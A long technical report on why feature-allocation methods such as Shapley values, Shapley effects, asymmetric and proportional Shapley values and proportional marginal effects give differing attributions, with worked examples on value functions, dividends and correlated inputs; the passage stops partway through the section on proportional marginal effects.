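# Comparing Feature Allocations in Interpretability: Why There Is No Agreed Metric and How to Choose Without One

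## What an allocation is and how much freedom it leaves

A feature allocation divides one number that describes a model's behaviour among the model's inputs, giving each input a share. For example, if a credit model scores an applicant 40 points below the average, an allocation might attribute 25 of those points to income, 20 to payment history and minus 5 to age. Interpretability researchers use allocations to help people understand the behaviour of machine-learning models. Engineers use them in sensitivity analysis, usually to divide the variance of a simulation's output among its uncertain inputs. Both groups borrow their mathematics from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn something together might split the proceeds.

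A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a person's income or one measured temperature. Interpretability researchers also use the word for a direction in a neural network's internal activations, but that meaning does not apply here.

### One prediction and one variance

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues work through a small example in *Shapley Residuals*. The model is f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, its three inputs are independent with mean zero, and the point to explain is (1, 1, 1). The prediction there is 3 and the average prediction is 0, so there are 3 units to divide among the three inputs.

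To divide them, we first need to know what the model would predict from each subset of the features without the rest. Such a subset is called a coalition, and a value function v gives every coalition a number. Kumar and colleagues define v as the average prediction when the features in the coalition have their observed values and the others vary at random. Fixing x1 at 1 raises the average from 0 to 1, so v(1) = 1. Fixing only x2 or only x3 leaves the average at 0, because the other still averages zero, so v(2) = v(3) = 0. Fixing x2 and x3 together gives v(23) = 2, and fixing all three gives v(123) = 3.

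The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in value when that feature joins a coalition. For x2 it is 0 if the coalition is empty or contains only x1, and 2 if the coalition contains x3. So x2 has no single effect for an analyst to report, which is why the task needs a rule.

The same method can divide a variance. A value function anchored to one instance explains an individual prediction, while one built on variance gives a feature's importance over a whole dataset (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024). *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) gives a variance example simple enough to use in every comparison of rules. It has three standard Gaussian inputs (mean 0, variance 1) and the model f = X1 + X2. X1 and X3 have correlation ρ, and X2 is independent of both. X3 is a proxy feature, meaning an input that the model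 does not use but that is correlated with one it does. The paper leaves ρ general, and this report sets it to 0.9, a strong correlation.

The value function is

v(A) = Var(E[f | X_A]) / Var(f).

Here E[f | X_A] is the best guess of the output given only the features in A. The more this guess varies from case to case, the more those features explain. Dividing its variance by Var(f), which is 1 + 1 = 2, gives the fraction of the output variance they explain. For X3 alone the best guess is 0.9·X3, whose variance is 0.81, so v(3) = 0.405. Once X1 is known, X3 adds nothing to the guess, so v(13) = v(1). *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives general formulas for linear models with Gaussian inputs, and these produce the same numbers.

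| Coalition | Best guess of f | Value v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2} | X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {3} | 0.9·X3 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| {1,2} | X1 + X2 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,3} | X1 | 0.5 | −0.405 |
| {2,3} | X2 + 0.9·X3 | 0.905 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | X1 + X2 | 1 | 0 |

(The last column is used below.) This v fills in the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, and a different convention would change the table. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) instead holds missing features at a fixed baseline, and under that convention X3 would have the value zero from the start.

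An allocation is a list of shares, one per feature, computed from a value function v. An allocation rule is a procedure that turns any value function into such a list. Most authors in this field require efficiency, which means that the shares add up to the whole quantity, v of all the features minus v of none (zero in both examples).

Song, Nelson and Staum note in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that the two most common variance-based measures may not sum to the total variance, which means they can fail efficiency. Both fail in the proxy example, where the value to be divided is 1. A first-order effect is the value of a feature alone. The three first-order effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.405, which sum to 1.405, about 40 per cent too much. A total effect is the value lost when one removes a feature and keeps the others. The three total effects are 0.095, 0.5 and 0, which sum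 to 0.595, about 40 per cent too little.

### Dividends

The overshoot in the first list has a definite location, and dividends find it. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. For a single feature that is just its own value. For a pair, one takes the value of the pair and subtracts the two single dividends; for a triple, one subtracts the dividends of all the singles and pairs inside it, and so on upwards. Written out in one line, the dividend of A is

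δ(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) · v(B), summed over all subsets B of A,

where |A| is the number of features in A. Adding up the dividends of every subset of A gives back v(A), and Delbianco and Tohmé recall that every value function has exactly one representation of this kind. Dividends therefore contain the same information as the coalition values in another arrangement.

In the proxy example, the single features have dividends 0.5, 0.5 and 0.405. The pair {1,3} has 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.405 = −0.405. The pairs {1,2} and {2,3} have 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.905 − 0.5 − 0.405 = 0, and the triple has 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.405 − 0.405) = 0. Every joint dividend involving X2 is zero because X2 enters the model through a separate term and is independent of the other two inputs. Iooss and Prieur show that under those conditions the value of any coalition containing X2 is the value of X2 alone plus the value of the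 rest.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) describes a dividend as the value that interaction among the members of a coalition creates. That fits the prediction example well, where the pair {2,3} has a dividend of 2 that comes from the product x2·x3. It fits the −0.405 here less well, because the model is a plain sum with no interaction, and the negative dividend comes entirely from the data. X1 alone explains half the variance and X3 alone explains 0.405 of it, but X1 already explains that 0.405, so the pair's dividend subtracts what would otherwise be counted twice.

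This problem cannot arise when the inputs are independent. The dividends of v are then the classical Sobol' indices, which Herin and colleagues note are non-negative and sum to one, so each is a share of the variance. We still have to choose how to divide the shares that belong to several features at once. Iooss and Prieur reviewed attempts to extend this decomposition to correlated inputs and found that none had produced a single unambiguous version.

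### One equation, many solutions

In the proxy example, efficiency requires only that the three shares satisfy s1 + s2 + s3 = 1. The equal split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfies this equation, as do (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the last of which assigns all the variance to the one feature the model never uses. An analyst can choose any two shares freely, and the equation then fixes the third. With d features there is still only one equation, so d − 1 shares remain free.

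Delbianco and Tohmé allow negative shares because, in their game, a negative share identifies a feature whose variation offsets that of others. Forbidding negative shares would not do much to single out one allocation, because it would cut the plane of solutions down to a triangle, which still has two dimensions.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that efficiency is the critical property for a feature allocation, because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. Efficiency may well be what makes a division meaningful, but it isn't enough to determine which division to use, since (0, 0, 1) is efficient. The paper treats the choice among efficient allocations as a further step, less crucial than the choice of value function.

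A stricter demand narrows things considerably. Suppose that each dividend must go to the members of its own coalition, in fractions that are not negative and add up to one. X1, X2 and X3 then start with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.405, and the only thing left to settle is how the −0.405 falls between X1 and X3. If a is the fraction of it that falls on X1, the shares are

s1 = 0.5 − 0.405a, s2 = 0.5, s3 = 0.405a, with a between 0 and 1.

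At a = 0, the proxy gets nothing and the two inputs that the model uses get half each. At a = 1, the proxy gets 0.405 even though it doesn't appear in the model, and X1 gets 0.095, less than a quarter of the proxy's share. The Shapley value, the best-known rule, splits every dividend equally, while its proportional relatives weight the split in various ways. All of these rules give allocations on this line, so for this model they differ only in the value of a.

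For general ρ, the disputed dividend is −ρ²/2. It is zero when X1 and X3 are independent, and then every rule that splits dividends among members gives the same answer. At ρ = 0.9, the choice of rule can move about 40 per cent of the output variance from one feature to the other, and the arithmetic is correct either way.

A case with one free number is about as simple as the problem gets. In a forecaster of retail orders that Delbianco and Tohmé analysed, the dividends include large terms for coalitions of up to five features, and an allocation has to assign each of those terms to individual features.

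### Why the summary loses information

No rule can make the choice unnecessary by fitting everything in the value function into the shares, because there are too few shares. With the empty coalition's value set to zero, a value function on d features consists of 2^d − 1 numbers that can vary independently, which is seven numbers for three features and 1,023 for ten. The retail forecaster has 15 features and therefore 32,768 coalitions, but an allocation has only 15 numbers. Il Idrissi and colleagues accordingly describe choosing an allocation as choosing how to summarise 2^d coalition values in d quantities.

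The Shapley value is linear, meaning that its shares for the sum of two value functions are the sums of its shares for each function. A linear rule like this loses exactly 2^d − 1 − d dimensions of information, because the coalition values can change in that many independent directions without changing any share. Continuous nonlinear rules also lose information, since none can map the coalition values to d shares and give every value function a different set of shares.

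Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley value fails to distinguish the model x1 + 2·x2·x3 from the plain sum x1 + x2 + x3. At the point (1, 1, 1), both models predict 3 and each feature gets a share of 1. In the plain sum, each feature keeps its own dividend of 1. In the other model, x1 keeps a dividend of 1, and x2 and x3 split a dividend of 2. Raising x2 from 1 to 2 increases the plain sum to 4 but the other model's prediction to 5. Using the shares to forecast the effect of changing x2 would therefore work only for the plain sum.

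Their second, more troubling case is an imaginary admissions model that scores applicants by f = g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 or −1 for two departments, and a positive score means admission. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected. The two single dividends are 1 each and the dividend of the pair is −2, so equal splitting gives both features a share of zero. A man applying to the same department would have scored 2 and been admitted, so gender decided the outcome even though its share is zero.

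A rule with a = 1 gives the model in the proxy example the allocation (0.095, 0.5, 0.405). It gives the same allocation to a model that adds up three independent inputs responsible for 9.5, 50 and 40.5 per cent of its variance. Removing the third feature lowers the additive model's explained variance by 40.5 per cent but has no effect on the explained variance in the proxy example.

An allocation loses no information when the value of every coalition is the sum of its members' separate values. Kumar and colleagues, following game theorists, call such value functions inessential. In an inessential function, the dividends of all pairs and larger groups are zero, and if each feature's share equals its own value, a reader can rebuild the entire table of coalition values from the shares. Correlated inputs and interacting inputs each break this condition, and most models that people want to explain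 have both.

So a summary has to drop something, and authors differ over what it should keep. Owen (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argues for dividing explained variance by the Shapley value, which never gives a feature negative importance and is available for any suitable function with finite variance. Herin and colleagues start from the same coalition values but propose a proportional rule, because the Shapley value can give credit to an input that the model does not use. Both rules are arithmetically correct and equally compatible with the table of coalition values, so choosing between them requires a standard from outside the table for judging which summary is better.

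## Fixing what is divided before comparing allocations

An analyst can compare two allocations as ways of dividing a quantity only if both divide the same quantity through the same value function. Otherwise, the difference between their shares reflects both how each allocation divides and what it divides.

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi and colleagues set out a three-step recipe. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, then a value function that equals this quantity when all features are known, and finally an allocation rule. In their view, the value function matters most, because no allocation rule can correct a badly chosen value function. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) agree that the value function is often the most consequential choice.

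The recipe constrains the value function very little. *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) points out that a quantity can be decomposed into coalition terms in infinitely many ways. Any value function that equals that quantity on the full set of features produces a decomposition, even a useless function that assigns the same quantity to every coalition.

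Analysts can also disagree about the quantity being divided without noticing. Sarpong and Commey take a classifier's prediction to be its raw score, before conversion to a probability, while *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) divides the probability that a network assigns to the digit 3. The choice of scale can determine whether a pair of features has a joint term to share out. Suppose the raw score is x1 + x2, both features equal 2, and a missing feature counts as zero. The raw scores for no features, either feature alone and both together are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the pair has a dividend of zero. The usual logistic conversion turns these scores into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give the pair a dividend of −0.28.

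### Conditional and interventional values

To compute the value of a coalition, we have to decide what happens to the features outside it. A conditional value function, like the one in the variance example, fills them in from their distribution given the known features:

v(A) = E[f(X) | X_A = x_A].

An interventional value function fills them in without regard to the known features. It fixes the features in A at their observed values and averages f over the ordinary distribution of the rest:

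v(A) = E[f(x_A, X_rest)].

Il Idrissi and colleagues use the model f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, whose inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. When ρ = 0.5, the average prediction is E[X1·X2] = 0.5, because X1 and X2 each average zero. The prediction at the point (1, 2) is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the amount to divide is the difference, 4.5.

Start with the conditional values. If X1 = 1, the expected value of X2 is 0.5, so v(1) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If X2 = 2, the expected value of X1 is 1, so v(2) = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. With two features there are only two orders of joining, and the Shapley value averages each feature's marginal contributions over them:

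x1: ½[(2 − 0.5) + (5 − 5)] = 0.75

x2: ½[(5 − 0.5) + (5 − 2)] = 3.75

For the interventional values, the missing feature averages zero whatever the other one is, so v(1) = 1 and v(2) = 2. The shares become

x1: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (5 − 2)] = 1.75

x2: ½[(2 − 0.5) + (5 − 1)] = 2.75

Both allocations sum to 4.5, so an efficiency check would not reveal that they come from different value functions, even though x1's share more than doubles from one to the other.

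For general inputs, the conditional share of x1 exceeds the interventional one by (ρ/2)·[(x1 + x1²) − (x2 + x2²)]. This difference is zero everywhere if the inputs are independent. Even when they are correlated, the shares in this model agree wherever x1 = x2. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two value functions yield different Shapley values whenever inputs are dependent is therefore right for models in general, but not for every prediction. An analyst who gets the same answer from both methods for one applicant can't conclude that the choice of method won't matter for the next.

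The conditional value function measures how far learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, including through what that feature reveals about the others. The interventional value function measures how the model's output changes when someone sets one of its inputs. However, it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur. With X2 fixed at 2, for example, it gives X1 = −2 about 47 times the weight that the conditional distribution does. The training data contain very few such cases, so the interventional shares partly reflect how the model extrapolates.

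### Many Shapley values for one model

Researchers often justify the Shapley value by a theorem that it is the only rule with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem does not single out one set of numbers. They list methods that retrain the model on every subset of features, average over conditional distributions, or substitute reference values, all of which use the Shapley value but give very different results. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". I would put it less strongly, because the theorem still holds for any given value function, as they accept, although it does not determine which one to use.

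Their main example is a model f = y² that ignores its other input, x. Almost all the data are split equally between the rows (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a third row, (5, 5), is very rare. At (5, 5) the prediction is 25, and the average is about 2.5. Since x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, knowing either value is enough to determine the prediction, and the conditional values are v(x) = v(y) = v(xy) = 25. The Shapley value gives each feature 11.25, so x gets half the credit even though the model does not use it. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an analyst doing a fairness audit could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it excludes.

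This example also shows why no rule can repair the value function. Swapping x and y leaves the coalition values unchanged, so any rule that uses only those values, and not the features' names, must give both the same share. The table doesn't show that the model ignores x. An interventional value function does capture this, because v(x) stays at 2.5, so x gets zero and y gets all 22.5.

Another of their objections is less convincing. They argue that conditional shares are not linear when two models are added together. They explain y² with y as its only feature, which gives y a share of 22.5, and a second model, f = x, with x as its only feature. For the model y² + x, however, y gets only (30 − 3.5)/2 = 13.25. But they change the list of features partway through. If both features are on the list throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The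 shares always add up this way for a fixed list, because conditional averages are linear in f. Two analysts therefore have to agree on the list of features too.

They also have to agree on how to estimate the conditional distribution. The simplest method averages the predictions over the training rows that match the known features. If every feature value of a case is unique in the data, any one feature matches only that row, so all features get equal shares whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The model used only three, but the conditional method also gave non-zero shares to the other seven. The shares changed again when they counted rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches, and they found no clear way to choose how much to smooth. So two analysts who both report "conditional Shapley values" may have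 used different value functions.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to set missing features to a fixed baseline. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive shares. They use extra axioms to prove a uniqueness result for this version too, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Where no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over randomly drawn baselines, which gives the interventional value function again.

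| Value function | No features | x1 | x2 | Both | Total to divide | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | (0.75, 3.75) |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | (1.75, 2.75) |
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | (2, 3) |

The baseline changes both the value function and the quantity being divided, which is now the distance from f(0, 0) = 0 rather than from the average of 0.5. Some programs draw each missing feature separately, as if the features were independent. Here that has the same effect and also produces the bottom row, because it sets the average of X1·X2 to zero.

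### Two value functions for one variance

A quantity of interest depends on a model and a distribution of inputs, so when a coalition is incomplete we can alter either one and keep the other fixed. A model-centred decomposition replaces the model with a reduced version that uses only the features in the coalition, while an input-centred decomposition changes the input distribution.

The value function v in the proxy example is model-centred, because it replaces f with the best guess from the features in A. We could instead keep f itself, fix all the features outside A, and measure how much f still varies on average:

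w(A) = E[Var(f | X_rest)] / Var(f).

By the law of total variance, this equals v(all features) minus v(all features except A), which is the value lost when A is removed. Game theorists call w the dual game of v. Both functions equal 1 on the full set of features, and both are in common use.

In the proxy example, the dual values of the single features are the total effects computed earlier, 0.095, 0.5 and 0. The dividend of the pair {1,3} changes sign, from −0.405 in v to +0.405 in w, because removing X1 loses little while X3 remains, but removing both loses a lot.

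The Shapley value gives (0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025) in both games, and it gives the same allocation for any game and its dual. When a feature joins a coalition S in the dual, its marginal contribution equals its marginal contribution in v when it joins all the other features outside S. If S contains the features that come before it in an order, those other features are the ones that come after it, so its contribution in each order of the dual equals its contribution in the reversed order of v. The Shapley value weights all orders equally, so the average is the same in both games.

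Rules that treat orders or members unequally can give different allocations for the two games. For example, splitting each dividend in proportion to the members' values alone gives X3 a share of 0.224 in v and zero in w. An analyst who reports a proportional division of variance therefore has to state which game it divides. Shapley effects don't require this because they are the same for both games.

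### An attempt at a single decomposition

Most of these difficulties would disappear if one value function could be shown to be the right one. For independent inputs, the conditional average is a strong candidate. Hoeffding proved in 1948 that a function of independent inputs splits uniquely into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair and so on, with all the terms uncorrelated, and conditional averages produce exactly these terms.

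*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to dependent inputs. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features, a property called hierarchical orthogonality, but terms for different features may still correlate. The paper extracts each term with an oblique projection, which removes the other terms along slanted directions, whereas a conditional average is a perpendicular projection. It proves that conditional averages give the same terms only if the inputs are independent.

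The theorem needs two assumptions. The first, non-perfect functional dependence, rules out inputs that other inputs determine exactly. A dataset with income, spending and savings would fail if savings always equaled income minus spending. The second, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, limits how strongly functions of one coalition can correlate with functions of another once we set aside what the coalitions share. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and the negatives of the largest such correlations elsewhere must be positive definite. With two Gaussian inputs the largest correlation is |ρ|, so at ρ = 0.5 the example above satisfies both assumptions. It does not satisfy the condition in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), which requires the joint density to stay above a fixed fraction of the density under independence.

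*Beyond Shapley Values* reports that the oblique approach gives shares of x1 + x1·x2/2 and x2 + x1·x2/2 for this model. At (1, 2) the shares are 2 and 3, which sum to 5, but only 4.5 is available. The 2023 derivation gives formulas only for two inputs that take the values 0 and 1, but its definition is enough to check the Gaussian case.

The reported shares treat the product x1·x2 as the joint term. Hierarchical orthogonality doesn't allow this, because E[X1·X2 | X1] = ρ·X1², so the product correlates with functions of X1 alone. Part of it has to move into the single-feature terms. Since the product is symmetric, we can try moving a·(X1² − 1) and a·(X2² − 1), which leaves the joint term

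r = X1·X2 − ρ − a·(X1² − 1) − a·(X2² − 1).

The average of r given X1 must be zero. Given X1, the average of X2² − 1 is ρ²·(X1² − 1), so the condition becomes ρ − a − a·ρ² = 0, and a = ρ/(1 + ρ²) = 0.4. The same value works for X2. At (1, 2) the terms are then

- constant: 0.5
- x1: 1 + 0.4·(1 − 1) = 1
- x2: 2 + 0.4·(4 − 1) = 3.2
- joint: 5 − 0.5 − 1 − 3.2 = 0.3

Splitting the joint term equally gives (1.15, 3.35), which sums to the required 4.5. The reported (2, 3) is the fixed-baseline answer from the table. *Beyond Shapley Values* praises that answer for matching the written formula more closely, but it does not follow from hierarchical orthogonality.

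Il Idrissi and colleagues note in the Hoeffding paper that choosing different complements, the spaces that hold the new terms at each level, could lead to a different decomposition. So the decomposition is unique only if we accept hierarchical orthogonality, and someone who wants the shares to mirror the formula has a reason to reject that condition.

The Hoeffding decomposition has an advantage for proxy features. If a model uses only X1 and X2, its decomposition in those two features already meets all the conditions, and by uniqueness every term involving X3 is zero. The Hoeffding decomposition also separates interaction from correlation when the quantity being divided is a variance. In the Gaussian example, the variance of f is 4.25. Under the conditional value function, the pair has a dividend of −1.25, which mixes the two effects. The Hoeffding paper instead reports the variance of each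 term and its covariance with the others. Here the joint term has variance 0.45, each single-feature term has variance 1.32, and the covariance between the single-feature terms adds 0.58 for each.

Computing the terms is becoming more practical. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an explicit set of building blocks for them. The method requires continuous inputs that lie in a bounded box and have a density between two positive limits, so it excludes Gaussians, which are unbounded. On six real datasets, estimates using only single features and pairs reproduced at least 85 per cent of the variance of the fitted models' predictions. They present the estimator as a proof of concept and leave its statistical accuracy for later work.

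### The interaction term still has to be shared

Even a unique decomposition does not determine an allocation. Its terms are the dividends of a game, as Ferrere and colleagues explain, and splitting them equally to get Shapley values is a separate step. The 0.3 in the example belongs to x1 and x2 jointly, and orthogonality gives no reason to prefer one way of splitting it over another. Giving all of it to x2 makes the shares (1, 3.5), and giving all of it to x1 makes them (1.3, 3.2).

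The room this leaves depends on the value function. If the pair's dividend may go to the two features in any non-negative fractions, the share of x1 can lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Value function | Dividend of the pair | Possible share of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Interventional | 2.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Hierarchically orthogonal | 0.3 | 1 to 1.3 |

These numbers only partly support the view that the value function matters most. Switching from conditional to interventional values changes x1's Shapley share by 1, but changing the rule on the interventional values can change x1's share by up to 2.5. The numbers better support the claim that a rule can't undo the choice of value function. The interventional Shapley share of 1.75 lies outside the conditional range, so no such split of the conditional dividends can produce it.

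Matching allocations don't prove that two analysts used the same value function either. At this point, splitting the pair's dividend in proportion to the single-feature dividends gives (1.125, 3.375) for both conditional and interventional values. The single-feature dividends are 1.5 and 4.5 in one case and 0.5 and 1.5 in the other, so their ratio is the same. The analysts could report identical shares here and disagree about almost every other input, so they need to compare their value functions before comparing their allocations.

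## The main allocation rules and how they divide shared credit

Analysts who agree on a value function must still decide how to divide the dividends that belong to several features at once. Most rules for doing this belong to the Weber set or the Harsanyi set. A Weber rule adds features one at a time and averages what each one contributes across orderings, while a Harsanyi rule splits each dividend among the members of its coalition.

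### Orders of joining and weights on dividends

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, looked for methods of evaluating the prospects of individual players, and the Weber set bears his name. Suppose the features join in some order π and each one receives its marginal contribution at the moment it joins. The analyst gives every order a probability p(π) and takes the average:

s_j = Σ p(π) · [v(features before j, plus j) − v(features before j)], summed over all orders π.

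In any one order, the contributions add up to the whole quantity because each step starts from the value the previous step reached. Any average over orders is therefore also efficient, meaning that its contributions add up to the same total.

The proxy example has six orders:

| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
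| 2, 3, 1 | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

X2 adds 0.5 no matter when it joins. X3 adds 0.405 if it joins before X1 and nothing if it joins later, so X3's share is 0.405 times the probability that it joins before X1. The Shapley value gives all d! orders the same probability, so X3 joins before X1 half the time and receives 0.2025.

The other family starts from dividends. Vasil'ev and van der Laan (2001), in *The Harsanyi Set for Cooperative TU-Games*, study all the allocations that one can produce by distributing each coalition's dividend among its members. A rule of this kind needs a weight λ_j(A) for every feature j in every coalition A. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one within each coalition. The shares are

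s_j = Σ λ_j(A) · δ(A), summed over all coalitions A that contain j.

Equal weights, λ_j(A) = 1/|A|, give the Shapley value again.

*Characterizations of the random order values by Harsanyi payoff vectors* (Derks, van der Laan and Vasilev, 2006) notes that every allocation in the Weber set also belongs to the Harsanyi set. This is because the dividend of A enters the running total only when the last member of A joins, and that member receives all of it. Averaging over orders therefore gives feature j a weight equal to the probability that j joins last among the members of A. If all orders are equally likely, each member is equally likely to join last, which is why the two definitions of the Shapley value agree.

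In the proxy example, X1 receives a fraction a of the −0.405, where a is the probability that X1 joins after X3. Both families therefore cover the whole line segment described earlier, along which X3's share ranges from 0 to 0.405.

In general the Harsanyi set is larger than the Weber set. Suppose three sensors always show the same reading and a model outputs that reading. Any one sensor explains all the variance, so every non-empty coalition has the value 1. The dividends are 1 for each sensor, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three. A Harsanyi rule can assign the first sensor the dividends of both its pairs and give the three-sensor dividend to another sensor, which leaves the first with 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. No distribution over orders can produce this share. To receive both pair dividends in full, the first sensor must always join after the other two, so it also receives the three-sensor dividend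 and ends with zero. As Herin and colleagues point out, shares in the Weber set are never negative if adding a feature can't lower a coalition's value, and explained variance meets that condition.

### The Shapley value and Shapley effects

Shapley effects are the Shapley value applied to explained variance. In the proxy example, they split the −0.405 equally between X1 and X3, which gives (0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025).

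Each share is the midpoint between the feature's first-order effect, which is what it adds when it joins first, and its total effect, which is what it adds when it joins last. The midpoint works here because no coalition of more than two features has a dividend. In larger examples, the calculation must also include what a feature adds when it joins in between. Iooss and Prieur show that with independent inputs, the first-order effect is a lower bound for the Shapley effect and the total effect is an upper bound. Here, correlation reverses the bounds for X1 and X3, whose first-order effects are larger than their total effects.

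Engineers who work with correlated inputs want shares they can read as percentages of the output variance and use to rank the inputs. Shapley effects work for this because they are non-negative and sum to one, and each share reflects both interactions and correlations. Treating all orders equally is also a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the features relate. Shapley described his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". Il Idrissi and colleagues make the same point in *Beyond Shapley Values* by noting that the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over orders, meaning that it assumes the least about them.

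The drawback is that X3 receives a share of the variance even though the model never uses it. For general ρ this share is ρ²/4, which can be almost a quarter. Specialists call this "Shapley's joke". Herin and colleagues accept that such a share can be meaningful, because X3 carries information about X1. But they object that an analyst who sees only the Shapley effects of a black-box model can't tell whether the model uses X3.

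### Asymmetric Shapley values

The analyst may know some of the causal relationships between features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that treating features symmetrically can hide these relationships, and instead proposes a non-uniform distribution over the orders in which features join. The usual choice excludes every order in which an effect joins before its cause and gives the remaining orders equal probability. With no causal information, no order is excluded and the rule gives the ordinary Shapley value.

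The method can be used with only partial causal knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an analyst who knows a single causal ancestor, puts it first and weights all orders of the other features equally. In the software that *shapr* (2025) documents, the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. Features within a group are treated equally. Advocates of the method value being able to use partial knowledge because a full causal analysis often requires a complete account of how the data arose.

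The method was designed for explaining predictions, but the same restriction on orders can be used to divide a variance. If X1 causes X3 in the proxy example, X1 has to join before X3, and the shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If X3 causes X1, the shares are (0.095, 0.5, 0.405). If a third variable outside the model causes both, neither has to join before the other, and the shares are the Shapley effects. The model, the correlation and the coalition values are the same in all three cases.

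An unused feature can therefore receive the largest share that either family allows. That makes sense if the analyst wants to trace the output to its root causes, since most of the variation that reaches the model through X1 then starts with X3. *Asymmetric Shapley values* also lets the analyst favor immediate causes by putting effects before causes. If X3 causes X1, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so two analysts who draw the same causal diagram can still get allocations at opposite ends of the segment.

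*shapr* also covers causal Shapley values, a related method that requires the user to state whether hidden common causes affect each group of features. This information determines how the method fills in missing features, so it changes the value function and not only the order in which features join.

### The proportional Shapley value

An analyst without a causal diagram might still want to treat features unequally, according to how much each can do alone. The proportional Shapley value uses the weights

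λ_j(A) = |v(j)| / Σ |v(i)|, summed over the members i of A.

In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi and colleagues use it alongside the Shapley value to divide the width and end points of a model's prediction intervals. They want a feature's share of joint value to reflect its individual contribution.

On the proxy example, this rule gives less credit than the Shapley value to X1, which the model uses, and more to its proxy, X3. X1 has a value of 0.5 alone and X3 has 0.405, so their weights are 0.5/0.905 = 0.552 and 0.448. The dividend they divide is negative, so the feature with the larger weight loses more. X1 loses 0.224 and X3 loses 0.181, which makes the shares about (0.276, 0.5, 0.224).

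Random orders lead to the same allocation if each order is built from last to first, with each draw choosing among the remaining features with probability proportional to each feature's value on its own. Strong features therefore tend to join late, when a proxy may already have explained much of what they could add.

For general ρ, the proxy's share is (ρ²/2)/(1 + ρ²), which exceeds its Shapley effect of ρ²/4 whenever 0 < |ρ| < 1. The relative difference is larger for weaker proxies. At ρ = 0.5 the share is 60 per cent larger than the Shapley effect (0.1 compared with 0.0625), while at ρ = 0.9 it is only about 10 per cent larger.

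The formula also has two practical problems. First, it is undefined when every member of a coalition has zero value alone but their joint dividend is not zero. This happens in the first example, x1 + 2·x2·x3, where x2 and x3 have a dividend of 2 to share and weights of 0/0. Giving both the same tiny positive value would produce an equal split, but that is an extra convention. Second, the weights depend on where the value function has its zero. In the Gaussian prediction example, the conditional values of the two features alone are 2 and 5, and the value with no features is 0.5. The raw values give x1 a share of 1.07. Subtracting 0.5 from every coalition's value first changes that share to 1.125, although every joint dividend stays the same. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a normalised version that subtracts this starting value, and an analyst who reports proportional shares should say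 which version they used.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects (PME) for factor fixing, the task of finding inputs that can safely be ignored. They wanted unused inputs to receive no share of the variance, even when correlated with used ones. PME starts from the dual game w, which scores a coalition by the explained variance lost when all its members are removed. It then applies a rule called the proportional value.

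The proportional value is easiest to compute through an auxiliary function R, called the ratio potential. It starts at 1 for the empty coalition and builds upwards:

R(A) = w(A) / Σ 1/R(A without j), summed over the members j of A.

The share of feature j is R(all features) / R(all features except j).

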